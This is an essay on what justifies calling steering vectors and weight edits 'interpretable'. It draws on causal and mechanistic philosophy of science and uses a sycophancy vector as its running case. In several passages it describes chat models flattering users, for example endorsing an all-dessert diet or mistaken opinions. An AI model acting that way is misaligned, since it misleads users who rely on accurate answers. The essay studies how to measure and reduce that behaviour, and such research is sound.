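# What would justify calling an alignment intervention interpretable

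## Weight edits, steering, and what "interpretable" claims about them

An alignment intervention is a change developers make to a trained AI model to try to make it safer or closer to what they intend. For language models, the systems behind chat assistants, the usual intervention is further training, which adjusts very many of the model's internal numbers at once. Weight edits and steering are more targeted. A weight edit rewrites a chosen part of the stored numbers, while steering shifts the model's intermediate results as it runs. Researchers and developers often call these targeted changes interpretable. The word suggests that somebody understands the change but doesn't specify what they understand, and the evidence needed to justify it depends a good deal on which meaning is intended.

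Interpretability is the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it at least to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that neural networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued the information present in language models' internals. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, which treats a network as a set of meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. Engineers now use many interpretability tools to change models as well as study them.

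### Layers, activations and the basic tools

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block made up of neurons transforms the list at each token separately. Each layer adds its results to the list it received, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer while processing an input. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, that list has 1,536 numbers for every token. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer computes. Unlike activations, they stay the same from one prompt to the next unless someone changes them.

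A weight edit is a targeted, lasting change to some of a model's weights, made without general retraining. The engineer picks a component, such as one feed-forward matrix W, works out a change ΔW, and replaces W with W + ΔW. Every later prompt runs through the changed matrix. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a version in which the engineer trains the chosen part on a small dataset and freezes the other weights. Other methods, including some forms of rank-one editing, compute the change from a formula.

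Steering leaves the weights alone. The engineer chooses a layer and adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activation there each time the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, and α is a single number that sets the strength. A positive α moves the activation along v, a negative α moves it the opposite way, and setting α to zero restores the original model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) uses this formula and adds the vector at every token.

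Researchers ablate, or remove, a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure how much the model's answer changes. They can also ablate a direction v by removing the part of each activation that lies along v. Steering with a negative α differs because it subtracts the same amount every time, even if the activation had nothing along v.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copies an activation from one run into the other. If copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run switches the answer from Rome to Paris, then something in that activation caused the switch. Repeating the swap layer by layer shows where the differences between the two runs affect the answer.

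A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers placed in the hidden layers. A probe reads the activations without changing the model. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

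A sparse autoencoder addresses a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It is a separate network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few items from a very large learned list. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of too many items at once. Each item, called a feature, is a direction in activation space that researchers propose as a unit of explanation. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which the feature is active and labels it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the field uses "feature" both for the thing inside the model and for what that thing is about, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The distinction matters because a researcher can find a real direction and give it the wrong label.

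### Making a sycophancy vector

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chat model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The standard recipe for steering against it comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They start from multiple-choice questions in which one answer flatters the user's stated opinion and the other does not. They run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer, and record the activation at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

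v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, sycophantic answer) − a(question, other answer)]

where a( ) is the activation at the chosen layer. An earlier method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of prompts; averaging over hundreds of pairs is supposed to cancel whatever is peculiar to any one of them. The resulting v points towards sycophancy, so an engineer who wants less of it subtracts the vector, which is to say uses a negative α.

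Their best-known illustration is a user who proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Adding the vector to Llama 2 produces a response that calls this a great idea. Subtracting it produces a response that describes desserts as high in sugar and fat and recommends a balanced diet. The multiple-choice results are less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, but adding the vector also lowered it, to 0.60.

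The subtraction in the recipe yields a vector for any two sets of activations. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) notes that a mean difference separates two sets of activations but does not necessarily show that the model uses that direction in deciding. The vector v also includes anything else that differs systematically between the two sets. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) raises this problem with the standard contrast. Because the researcher forces two different answers, the vector may mix sycophancy with the representation of the answer itself. The paper proposes instead holding the answer fixed and comparing the same question with and without the user's opinion.

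The vector v may also represent very little. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction that separates cases where a model drops a correct answer under pushback from cases where it holds firm. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the direction from a 52-case pilot scored 0.81 on the data that produced it and 0.53 on unseen questions. With more data, the best scores on unseen questions were 0.58 and 0.55 in the two models, while the same procedure perfectly separated prompts with pushback from prompts without it, which served as a control. The finding covers two small models and one position in the text, so it does not rule out such a direction elsewhere, but it shows that the procedure can easily produce a convincing vector from noise.

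### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose a developer builds such a vector, subtracts it at layer 13 of a chat model, and writes in the release notes, "We fixed sycophancy with an interpretable intervention." A reader could understand that sentence in at least five ways.

| Kind of claim | The developer's sentence, written out |
|---|---|
| Effect | "Subtracting this vector, at this layer and strength, makes the model agree less often with users' mistaken opinions on our test questions." |
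| Location | "Layer 13 is where the model computes its sycophancy." |
| Content | "The vector represents sycophancy, as opposed to agreement, politeness or anything else nearby." |
| Mechanism | "We know which parts of the model turn a user's opinion into a flattering reply, how those parts work together, and where the subtraction interrupts them." |
| Decision | "When the model told this user that her business plan was weak, we know the reasons for that reply and can give them to her." |

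The effect claim is the easiest to support, since the developer can measure replies with and without the vector. The developer still needs to report the conditions under which the effect was measured, because the Llama 2 results show that a vector can produce a striking reply to one open question but a modest shift on a multiple-choice test.

Successful steering at a layer is weaker evidence than it seems that the behaviour is computed there. Engineers usually try several layers and keep the one where steering works best, which need not be the one that computes the behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a published example of the stronger reading. They convert a steering vector into small weight edits to individual attention heads and neurons, call the edits interpretable, and say the method reveals which components govern a behaviour. In their tests, the edits beat the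 strongest steering baseline by 17.2% in safety at matched general performance, which is good evidence of an effect. But they choose components by how closely each one's average output aligns with the steering vector. This alignment is a reason to suspect that a component governs the behaviour. To confirm it, we would want to know what happens when that component alone is changed, and whether changing other components works equally well.

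The content claim can fail even when the effect is large. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with users who took opposite sides of each topic, such as preferring cats to dogs or dogs to cats. Steering from agreement towards disagreement cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed both sides. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test on opinions alone would have missed this, and "sycophancy vector" seems too narrow a name for the vector. Other vectors can also produce much of the same effect. Kelkar and colleagues steered with existing vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which were not built to target sycophancy and were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector. On average, these achieved 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect in one model and 98% in another.

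To judge whether the vector's name is right, we can use three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property, adapted in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). First, the activation must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the relevant task. Third, inserting the information where it does not belong must be able to make the model mistake one kind of input for another. The averaging recipe tests at most the first condition, and subtracting the vector partly tests the second. A vector for agreement in general could pass both tests, so passing them would not show that the name is right.

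A mechanism claim describes parts and how they work together, which the steering formula does not do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with refusal, where a chat model declines harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, researchers can claim that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

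A decision claim is about a single reply, so an average over test questions does not settle it. The developer can partly test such a claim by running the user's prompt again without subtracting the vector. If the verdict on the user's business plan changes, the subtraction affected it. The rerun does not show what in the plan, or in the rest of the model, led to the criticism, which is probably what the user wants to know.

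### Models, interventions and tools

Some of the confusion comes from using "interpretable" for three different things. The first is a model. Williams and colleagues note the common division between building models that are interpretable by design and trying to interpret a black box afterwards. Steerling, a 2026 model, was designed to be interpretable. For a given piece of output, users can look up the influential words in the prompt, the contributing concepts and similar training examples. Even so, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which presents Steerling, separates interpretability (understanding why the model produced an output) from controllability (the ability to steer the model).

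An intervention is interpretable in its own right when people understand what it changes and why that change produces the behaviour, even if the rest of the model is opaque. Many descriptions establish only that the intervention was found with interpretability tools, which does not mean that anyone understands it. Our developer used activations throughout, but could have done so by following a recipe, without knowing what the vector represents or what happens after layer 13.

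The developer could instead have put an instruction in front of every conversation, such as "Point out mistakes in the user's reasoning, even if the user sounds sure." This doesn't edit the model's internals, but anyone can read the instruction, say what it is for, and think of cases where it might misfire. Most people could not do that with a list of several thousand numbers. How the model turns the instruction into behaviour remains unknown. So the prompt does well on content, at least for what the developer asked for, but no better than the vector on mechanism.

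Steering can still be a good tool. Panickssery and colleagues found that for most behaviours they tested, steering could shift the model further than a system prompt alone. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how an interpretability team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work it can validate on concrete tasks, and cites a case at Anthropic where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Usefulness may be enough for a team with those aims, but a developer who advertises the result as interpretable also has to justify that claim.

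### "Mechanistic", and three standards

Calling a method "mechanistic interpretability" does not meet that burden, because people disagree about what the term means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses. The strict use covers work that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one covers any description of a model's internals. The other two refer to the output of a particular research community and to the whole field of interpretability. Olah coined the term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to reserve it for explanations that are falsifiable and give the real causal steps inside the model. They ask that an explanation match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. The sycophancy vector comes from activations, so it is mechanistic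 in the loose sense, but it is at best a starting point for work that would be mechanistic in the strict sense.

Three standards give "interpretable" a more definite meaning. The interventionist standard, which draws on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, concerns how the model's behaviour would change if something inside it changed. The developer meets it by showing which interventions affect sycophancy, which comparable ones do not, and under what conditions this holds.

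To meet the mechanistic standard, an explanation must identify the parts that produce the behaviour, what each part does, and how they are organised. A vector that reliably reduces flattery does not meet this standard until someone can explain what the vector acts on and how that changes the reply.

The legal standard is met when the people affected by a decision, and the regulators who oversee it, get the explanation the law entitles them to. That explanation must give the reasons for a particular outcome in a form the recipient can use, so a finding that satisfies researchers may do little to help the user with the business plan.

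## The interventionist standard: what changes when something is changed

The interventionist standard starts from the idea that if X causes Y, then changing X in the right way changes Y. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds on this a theory of explanation in which an explanation has to show what would happen if things had been different. A physicist who uses Coulomb's law to explain the electric field around a charged wire can also work out the field around a wire with more charge, or one bent into a circle, and can see that it makes no difference whether the wire is copper or iron. With an explanation of sycophancy, our developer could likewise work out how often the model would flatter its users if something inside it were different, and which internal differences would not matter.

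### What counts as an intervention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses two cases to show that a deliberate manipulation followed by a change in the outcome is not enough to establish causation. In the first, a barometer reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Turning the dial cannot start a storm, but if an experimenter checks the pressure and sets the dial to match, the reading will still correlate with the weather and the dial will seem to have an effect. In the second, patients given a useless drug recover through the placebo effect, so giving the drug changes the outcome even though the drug itself does nothing.

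Woodward's conditions exclude these cases. Call the experimenter's act I, the thing she wants to change X, and the outcome Y. Then I is a proper intervention on X if:

1. the change in X is due entirely to I;
2. I affects Y only through X, unlike the doctor's act;
3. I is not correlated with any other cause of Y, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y, unlike the setting of the dial.

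X causes Y if some intervention of this kind would change Y, or the probability of Y. The conditions on an intervention already mention causes, so the theory does not reduce causation to something simpler. Woodward accepts this but argues that it does no harm in practice, because an experimenter can check the conditions without knowing beforehand whether X causes Y. She does need to know how her intervention works and what else affects Y.

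The size of an effect depends on the background. The encyclopedia entry defines the effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background B, as

effect = Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B)

where "do x" means that an intervention sets X to x. For our developer, Y could be the share of mistaken opinions that the model endorses. B would then include the test questions, any standing instructions to the model and the settings for sampling its replies.

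If X is the activation at layer 13, steering does well on all three conditions. The developer knows exactly what the code added, and within a single pass through the model, everything after layer 13 changes only because that activation changed. Running the same questions with and without the vector addresses the third condition. The encyclopedia's version of the first condition is stricter, since it requires the intervention to cut X off from all its earlier causes. Activation patching does this by replacing the activation, whereas a steered activation still varies with the prompt. I doubt the difference matters much for measuring the effect of a fixed shift.

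Sycophancy, however, is a different variable. Adding the vector is a proper intervention on sycophancy only if it changes nothing else that affects the reply. If the vector also makes the model curt, less confident, or more inclined to start answers with "No", it affects the reply by other routes, as the doctor's act did.

Weight edits raise a similar problem. Steering changes the value of an activation, whereas a weight edit changes how a layer responds to every input it receives. Woodward's second condition also requires an intervention to leave the relationships between Y and its other causes unchanged. An engineer who edits a matrix to change one fact can't assume the edit meets this condition, because many other inputs pass through the same matrix.

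### One vector, two concepts

Here is a worked example with invented numbers. Suppose two things inside a chat model affect how often it endorses a user's mistaken opinion. Sycophancy (S) is the weight it gives to what the user wants to hear, and politeness (P) is its general reluctance to contradict people. Both range from 0 to 10 and start at 5. The developer's vector contains both, so subtracting it lowers each to 2.

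Suppose the percentage of mistaken opinions a model endorses depends on sycophancy (S) and politeness (P). In model A, the percentage is 10 + 2S + 6P, so politeness has the larger effect. In model B, it is 10 + 6S + 2P, so sycophancy has the larger effect.

| What the developer does | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (S = 5, P = 5) | 50% | 50% |
| Subtracts the vector (S = 2, P = 2) | 26% | 26% |
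| Lowers sycophancy alone (S = 2, P = 5) | 44% | 32% |
| Lowers politeness alone (S = 5, P = 2) | 32% | 44% |

The developer sees agreement fall from 50% to 26% and announces that reducing sycophancy cut it by 24 points. Reducing sycophancy accounts for 18 of those points in model B but only 6 in model A, where the rest come from making the model less polite. The steering test gives the same result in both models, and more tests with the same vector won't distinguish them. At half strength, for example, agreement falls by 12 points in both.

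To tell the models apart, the developer needs an intervention that moves sycophancy and politeness in different proportions, such as a second vector that lowers politeness alone. She also needs to check that it does so, which she might do by measuring politeness on prompts where the user has no opinion to flatter, such as a refund request that the model has to turn down.

An effect can also be hidden when a cause acts along more than one path. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a case in which X affects Y along two paths that cancel exactly, so changing X alone doesn't change Y. X is still a direct cause, because Y would respond to X if the experimenter held the other path fixed. Similarly, a steering vector that leaves the agreement rate unchanged may be lowering sycophancy while raising something else that makes the model agree.

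### How far the relationship holds

A relationship that passes the basic test may hold only over a limited range. Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on the things it relates, and invariance comes in degrees. Water and fertiliser make a plant grow taller by a predictable amount over some range, but not if somebody uses a hundred times the usual dose or heats the plant to 1,000°C. Within that range the relationship explains the plant's height, even if nobody can say exactly where the range ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks.

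In Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice test, subtracting a sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers less likely, but adding it also made them slightly less likely. A report of the subtraction alone would be accurate, but readers would probably assume that adding the vector increased sycophancy.

A relationship can also hold under some background conditions, meaning conditions it does not mention, and fail under others. For example, smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and in different environments. A developer would want to know whether the vector still works in other languages, in long conversations and with users who argue back. Some checks of this kind are too easy to show much. Woodward's example is the generalisation that all the coins in his pocket are dimes, which stays true whatever the weather but becomes false if a penny is added. Rerunning the sycophancy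 test with the questions in a new order is a similarly weak check, because the order is unlikely to affect whether the vector works. A harder check would use a kind of flattery that the questions used to build the vector did not cover.

On Woodward's view, a relationship that holds under a wider range of interventions gives a deeper explanation. Holding under more interventions is different from applying to more systems. If the same recipe reduced sycophancy in ten other models, that would be useful to know, but the developer would learn nothing more about what sycophancy depends on in this model.

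### Choosing the right variable

A causal claim is proportional if it describes the cause at the right level of detail. In an exchange on The Brains Blog's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward uses the stock example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The scarlet colour caused the peck" passes the basic test, but "the red colour caused the peck" is better because crimson would also have made the pigeon peck.

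A steering vector can be misnamed in a similar way. "Sycophancy" was too narrow a name for Buchan's vector, which reduced agreement with plain facts as well as with opinions. But "agreement" seems too broad, since the vector reduced agreement with opinions much more, so perhaps no ordinary word fits.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that the theory has no good way to settle such questions because it doesn't limit which variables we may use. She argues that it either gives no reason to prefer a high-level explanation to a low-level one, or favors explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. Both problems are easy to reproduce here. With a complete list of activations and weights, we could answer more what-if questions than with any description in terms of sycophancy. At the other extreme, we could define a variable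 that is "on" whenever the activation is one that leads to flattery, but this variable would explain nothing, even though it would match flattery perfectly.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, replies with a revised account of proportionality and conditional irrelevance. Details are conditionally irrelevant if they make no further difference to the outcome once the value of the higher-level variable is fixed. For example, the pressure of a thin gas depends on its temperature and volume, and given those, the position of each molecule hardly matters. Chris Hitchcock, in the same Brains Blog exchange, offers a remedy for the empty variables. If a 32-pound picture falls from a hook that holds 20 pounds, we could cite a made-up variable, "heavier than 20 pounds", but weight in pounds is more useful because we can also use it to work out the postage and whether we can lift the picture.

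I think these replies show how a developer could justify calling a vector "sycophancy", though they don't show that any vector meets that standard. She would have to find that the same internal quantity predicts the multiple-choice answers, the verdict on the all-dessert diet and the feedback on a business plan, and that once she knows its value, other details of the activation add little to those predictions. That is an empirical question, and a model might have no such quantity.

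### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can also push the model into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. In a model with only two numbers in each activation, the natural activations might fill a disc of radius r. A patch could combine the first number of an activation at the disc's right edge, (r, 0), with the second number of one at its top edge, (0, r). The resulting point, (r, r), is √(r² + r²), or about 1.4r, from the centre, well outside the disc. They prove a similar result for almost any shape.

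They also tested three common methods on language models: patching along a mean difference, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a method that searches for the subspace carrying a chosen variable. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural activations differ from each other. Some published experiments have multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

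This does not make such experiments invalid, as Grant and colleagues point out. If later layers ignore the unnatural part of an activation, it doesn't undermine claims about the output. The worry is that the altered activation may switch on a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The researcher may then see the behaviour she predicted, but produced by a mechanism unrelated to how the model normally works. Or the intervention may cause a second change that her test does not detect. Grant and colleagues demonstrate these cases in small constructed networks, which shows that they can occur, but we don't know how often they occur in chat models.

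How much an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. A developer who ships a model with the vector permanently subtracted can measure what that model does, even if its activations are unnatural, although she should still worry about a second change she hasn't detected. Unnatural activations are much weaker evidence for a claim about how the original model produces flattery.

One remedy is to keep the steered activation among the natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares ordinary steering, which moves in a straight line, with steering that follows the curved surface on which natural activations lie. If those activations formed a ring, for instance, ordinary steering between opposite points would cross the empty middle, while the second method would stay on the ring.

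This helps with realism but not necessarily with the entangled vector. If sycophancy and politeness always rise and fall together in the model's ordinary replies, then every path through natural activations changes both. Separating them would require a state that the model never enters on its own. The developer then has to choose between a realistic intervention and a specific one.

### Are neural networks the ideal laboratory?

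A researcher studying a neural network can record every activation, rerun the same prompt, and change a single number while everything computed before it stays the same. Neuroscientists have brain stimulation, drugs and light-controlled neurons, but none of these is as exact. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, argue that this control lets researchers do more than remove neurons, because they can also edit a pattern spread over many neurons and check whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts.

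One example is a study of subject–verb agreement in BERT, an earlier language model. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word was inside a relative clause, such as "that the dogs chase" in "the cat that the dogs chase". They used the probes to find the part of activation space that carries this information. They could then flip it, so that the model treated a word outside the clause as inside it, or the reverse, without changing other information. Linguistic theory predicts that one flip should increase errors in choosing the verb form and the other should reduce them. An intervention that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce both changes.

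The developer has real control, but only over numbers. She may know α to ten decimal places without knowing how much she has changed sycophancy, or whether she has changed anything else, just as a pharmacist who weighs a tablet to the microgram knows the dose but not which organs it affected. Woodward also expects the parts of a well-understood system to be separately changeable. Engineers usually design machines that way, but nobody designed language models so that sycophancy could be changed without changing politeness.

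For some questions, the best intervention is on the prompt. A researcher can delete the user's opinion and keep the question, so she knows what changed in terms a reader can understand. This tests whether stated opinions affect answers, but not what inside the model causes the effect. Neural networks are probably the best place to do experiments on activations, but researchers still have to show that these are also experiments on concepts. Since the experiments are so easy to rerun, it seems fair to expect researchers to run the comparisons that would show this.

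### Pearl's ladder and identifiability

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with refusal, and their example also applies to sycophancy.

On the first rung, we ask whether activations at layer 13 predict which replies will be flattering. If they do, flattery is decodable from that layer, but we can't say that the layer computes it or that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where somebody with good enough instruments might read the word from the ripples even though the pond doesn't use it.

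On the second rung, we subtract the vector and compare how often the model flatters users before and after. As with refusal, a drop supports a claim about the tested conditions, but not about the mechanism or about users who seek approval in ways we didn't test.

The third rung is about a single case, such as the model telling a user that eating only dessert was a great idea. The question is what change to the model's activations would have made it disagree. A correct answer holds for that run, but we can't assume that the same change would work for other users.

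Joshi and colleagues hold that answering third-rung (counterfactual) questions takes more than an intervention. We have to infer the unrecorded factors that shaped the original run, change the activation, and then work out the result with those factors held fixed. Ordinary patching performs only the second step. For questions purely about activations, the full procedure may be stricter than necessary. If the developer has saved the prompt, the weights and the random seed, little or nothing remains to infer, and a rerun seems to give the answer. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer. The requirement is easier to justify for questions about sycophancy, because sycophancy is not a variable in the model's equations and somebody has to supply and defend the link between the numbers and the concept.

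Choosing the right rung is not enough. In the invented example, the developer asked a second-rung question and ran a second-rung experiment, but still could not tell model A from model B. Four terms help explain what went wrong.

The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question, here the drop in agreement when sycophancy alone falls from 5 to 2. The intervention class is the set of available manipulations, which for her was subtracting one vector at various strengths. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that predict the same results under every manipulation in that class. If agreement is 10 + aS + bP, her results fit every model in which a + b = 8.

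An estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. The total effect of subtracting the vector is identifiable because it is 3(a + b) = 24 points in every case. The effect of sycophancy alone is 3a, which could be anything from 0 to 24 points if neither concept lowers agreement. A new kind of intervention could narrow that range, but better statistics would not. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

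They also match common methods to the evidence each one supplies. The table below combines several of their comparisons.

| Method | What people often conclude | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The model uses this concept. | The concept is decodable from the activations (association). |
| Sparse autoencoder | These features are the model's own concepts. | The features are one sparse way to reconstruct the activations (association). |
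| Automatic feature label | The feature means what its label says. | The label predicts when the feature is active on new text (association). |
| Steering | The model has an internal variable for this concept. | Adding the vector shifts the output (intervention). |
| Circuit discovery | This circuit is the mechanism. | Disabling the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts (intervention). |

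Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. They scored the wording of each claim and the method behind it by rung. In 53.5% of cases the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, typically because a paper used a word such as "encodes" or wrote of "the circuit" after a patching experiment. Excluding phrases that may only be convention lowers the figure to 47%.

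This was a pilot study, and language models did the scoring. Seven of them agreed only moderately on the size of the gap, and papers got no credit for qualifying their claims later on. I take the result as a sign that the problem is common, but not as a measure of how common.

### What the developer may claim

The effect claim meets the standard if the developer states the layer, the strength and the test conditions. If she drops the conditions and says the vector makes the model less sycophantic in general, the claim fails, because one set of prompts tests the effect against only one background. Only tests against other backgrounds can show how far the effect holds.

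The standard supports a modest version of the location claim, that intervening at layer 13 changes how often the model flatters. It doesn't support saying that the model computes sycophancy there, because other layers might work equally well and the model might flatter without this one. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions. The developer could copy activations from a blunt run into a flattering one to see whether the flattery stops, then copy them the other way to see whether it starts. Even if both tests succeed, another layer might pass them too.

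To support the content claim, she needs evidence that distinguishes sycophancy from whatever changes with it. A probe that detects flattery does not show that the model can be steered along the probe's direction, and even if steering works, the direction may be mislabeled. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking whether a label still fits when researchers build the contrast from different sets of examples, since two concepts that always occur together in one set may occur separately in another. How strict she needs to be depends on her purpose. If she only wants fewer false endorsements and accepts a blunter model, the entangled vector may be good enough, but she should not call it a sycophancy vector.

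The decision claim needs evidence from the third rung. Rerunning with the same seed but without the subtraction provides some of that evidence, but it doesn't give the user the reasons she wants for the criticism of her business plan.

The interventionist standard requires least for the mechanism claim. Woodward counts a relationship as explanatory if it can be used to answer what-if questions over some range, even if nobody knows what happens between cause and effect. By that measure, a well-tested steering vector gives a real, though shallow, explanation of how often a model flatters its users. Philosophers of mechanism also want to know about the parts, and some use a test called mutual manipulability, which requires that changing a part changes the behaviour and vice versa.

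## The mechanistic standard: parts, activities and organisation

Philosophers define mechanisms differently, but many accept the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for it. In the greenhouse effect, the entities include the sun, the Earth and certain gases, and their activities include giving off and absorbing radiation. The organisation includes the gases' position around the Earth, since the same gases sealed in tanks on the ground would not warm the planet.

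Every mechanism is a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, so our developer can't look for "the mechanism of a language model". She has to name a phenomenon first. Suppose she chooses the model's tendency to endorse a mistaken claim more often when the user has said he believes it. A part of the model that contributes to this tendency might not matter when the model praises a bad poem.

Woodward proposed a stricter definition in 2002. On his account, a description of a mechanism is acceptable only if:

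1. it describes an organised set of parts;
2. the rule it gives for each part's behaviour still holds when someone intervenes on that part;
3. each of these rules can change without the others changing;
4. a reader can work out from all this how the output would vary if someone altered the parts or their inputs.

Language models seem most likely to fail the third condition, modularity. The minimal definition omits it, so it can include systems whose parts are only partly separable. The fourth condition is still worth keeping, because a description that fails it is little more than a list of parts.

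### Which parts belong to the mechanism

When something touches the head of the roundworm *C. elegans*, the worm backs away. Some of its cells contribute to this and others don't. Philosophers call the relation between a mechanism and the parts that do contribute constitutive relevance. Mutual manipulability, the test that the philosopher Carl Craver proposed for it in 2007, has three conditions. A part X belongs to the mechanism for what a system S does if:

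1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes what S does;
3. some change to what S does changes X's activity.

A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML passes the test because it is inside the worm, disabling it interferes with the worm's retreat, and it fires when an experimenter makes the worm retreat.

The second condition helps to identify side effects. Blood flow to parts of the brain increases while a person does a mental task, but preventing the increase doesn't stop the person from doing the task, so Craver concluded that the blood flow is not part of the mechanism. The third condition deals with the opposite case. Opening a window cools an overheated house, and the window is part of the house, but we wouldn't call the window part of the heating system because turning up the heating doesn't open it.

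Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argued that no experiment can meet the third condition. Craver had adopted Woodward's account of interventions, on which an intervention may affect the outcome only through the thing it targets. Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when somebody touches it. Potassium leaves certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. Suppose a botanist wants to show that changing the folding changes the release of potassium. The argument against her has four steps:

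1. The folding cannot change unless something in the cells changes too.
2. So whatever changes the folding also changes some of the events in the cells.
3. A whole does not cause its own parts, so the change in the cells did not come about through the folding.
4. So the botanist's touch reaches the cells by a separate route, which Woodward's conditions forbid.

The touch is a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, just as low air pressure is a common cause of a barometer reading and a storm. The same argument applies to every mechanism, so if mutual manipulability were a requirement, nothing would count as a component. Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini developed the objection further in 2017. One reply is that wholes and parts do cause each other, but most philosophers of mechanism reject this.

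### Matched experiments

In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied that the objection rests on a misleading picture of the experiments. A scientist who "makes the worm retreat" does not act on the retreat as a whole. She taps the worm's head, which is the input to a process, and the worm's backward movement is the output. The components are whatever lies causally between the two. To show that a part is a component, she needs three experiments and a match between them:

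- Inhibit: she supplies the input while suppressing the part's activity, and the output changes or fails to occur.
- Stimulate: she drives the part directly, and the output occurs.
- Observe: she supplies the input and finds that the part becomes active while the output occurs.
- Match: the activity she suppresses or produces must be the same kind of activity that she observes, and its values must fall in an overlapping range.

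Inhibiting or stimulating a part is a bottom-up experiment, because the scientist measures the effect on the whole process. Observing a part is top-down, because she starts the whole process and measures what happens in the part.

Craver and colleagues added the matching condition because a vague word such as "activation" can cover different activities. A tap on the worm's head might make a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, while an experimenter stimulates it at a steady 80 pulses a second. If the worm turns both times, the experimenter still hasn't shown that the bursts make it turn. The amount of firing matters as well. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation of ALML can kill the cell, but firing doesn't link brushing to cell death, because brushing never produces firing that extreme. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two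 activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap enough.

### Testing the sycophancy vector

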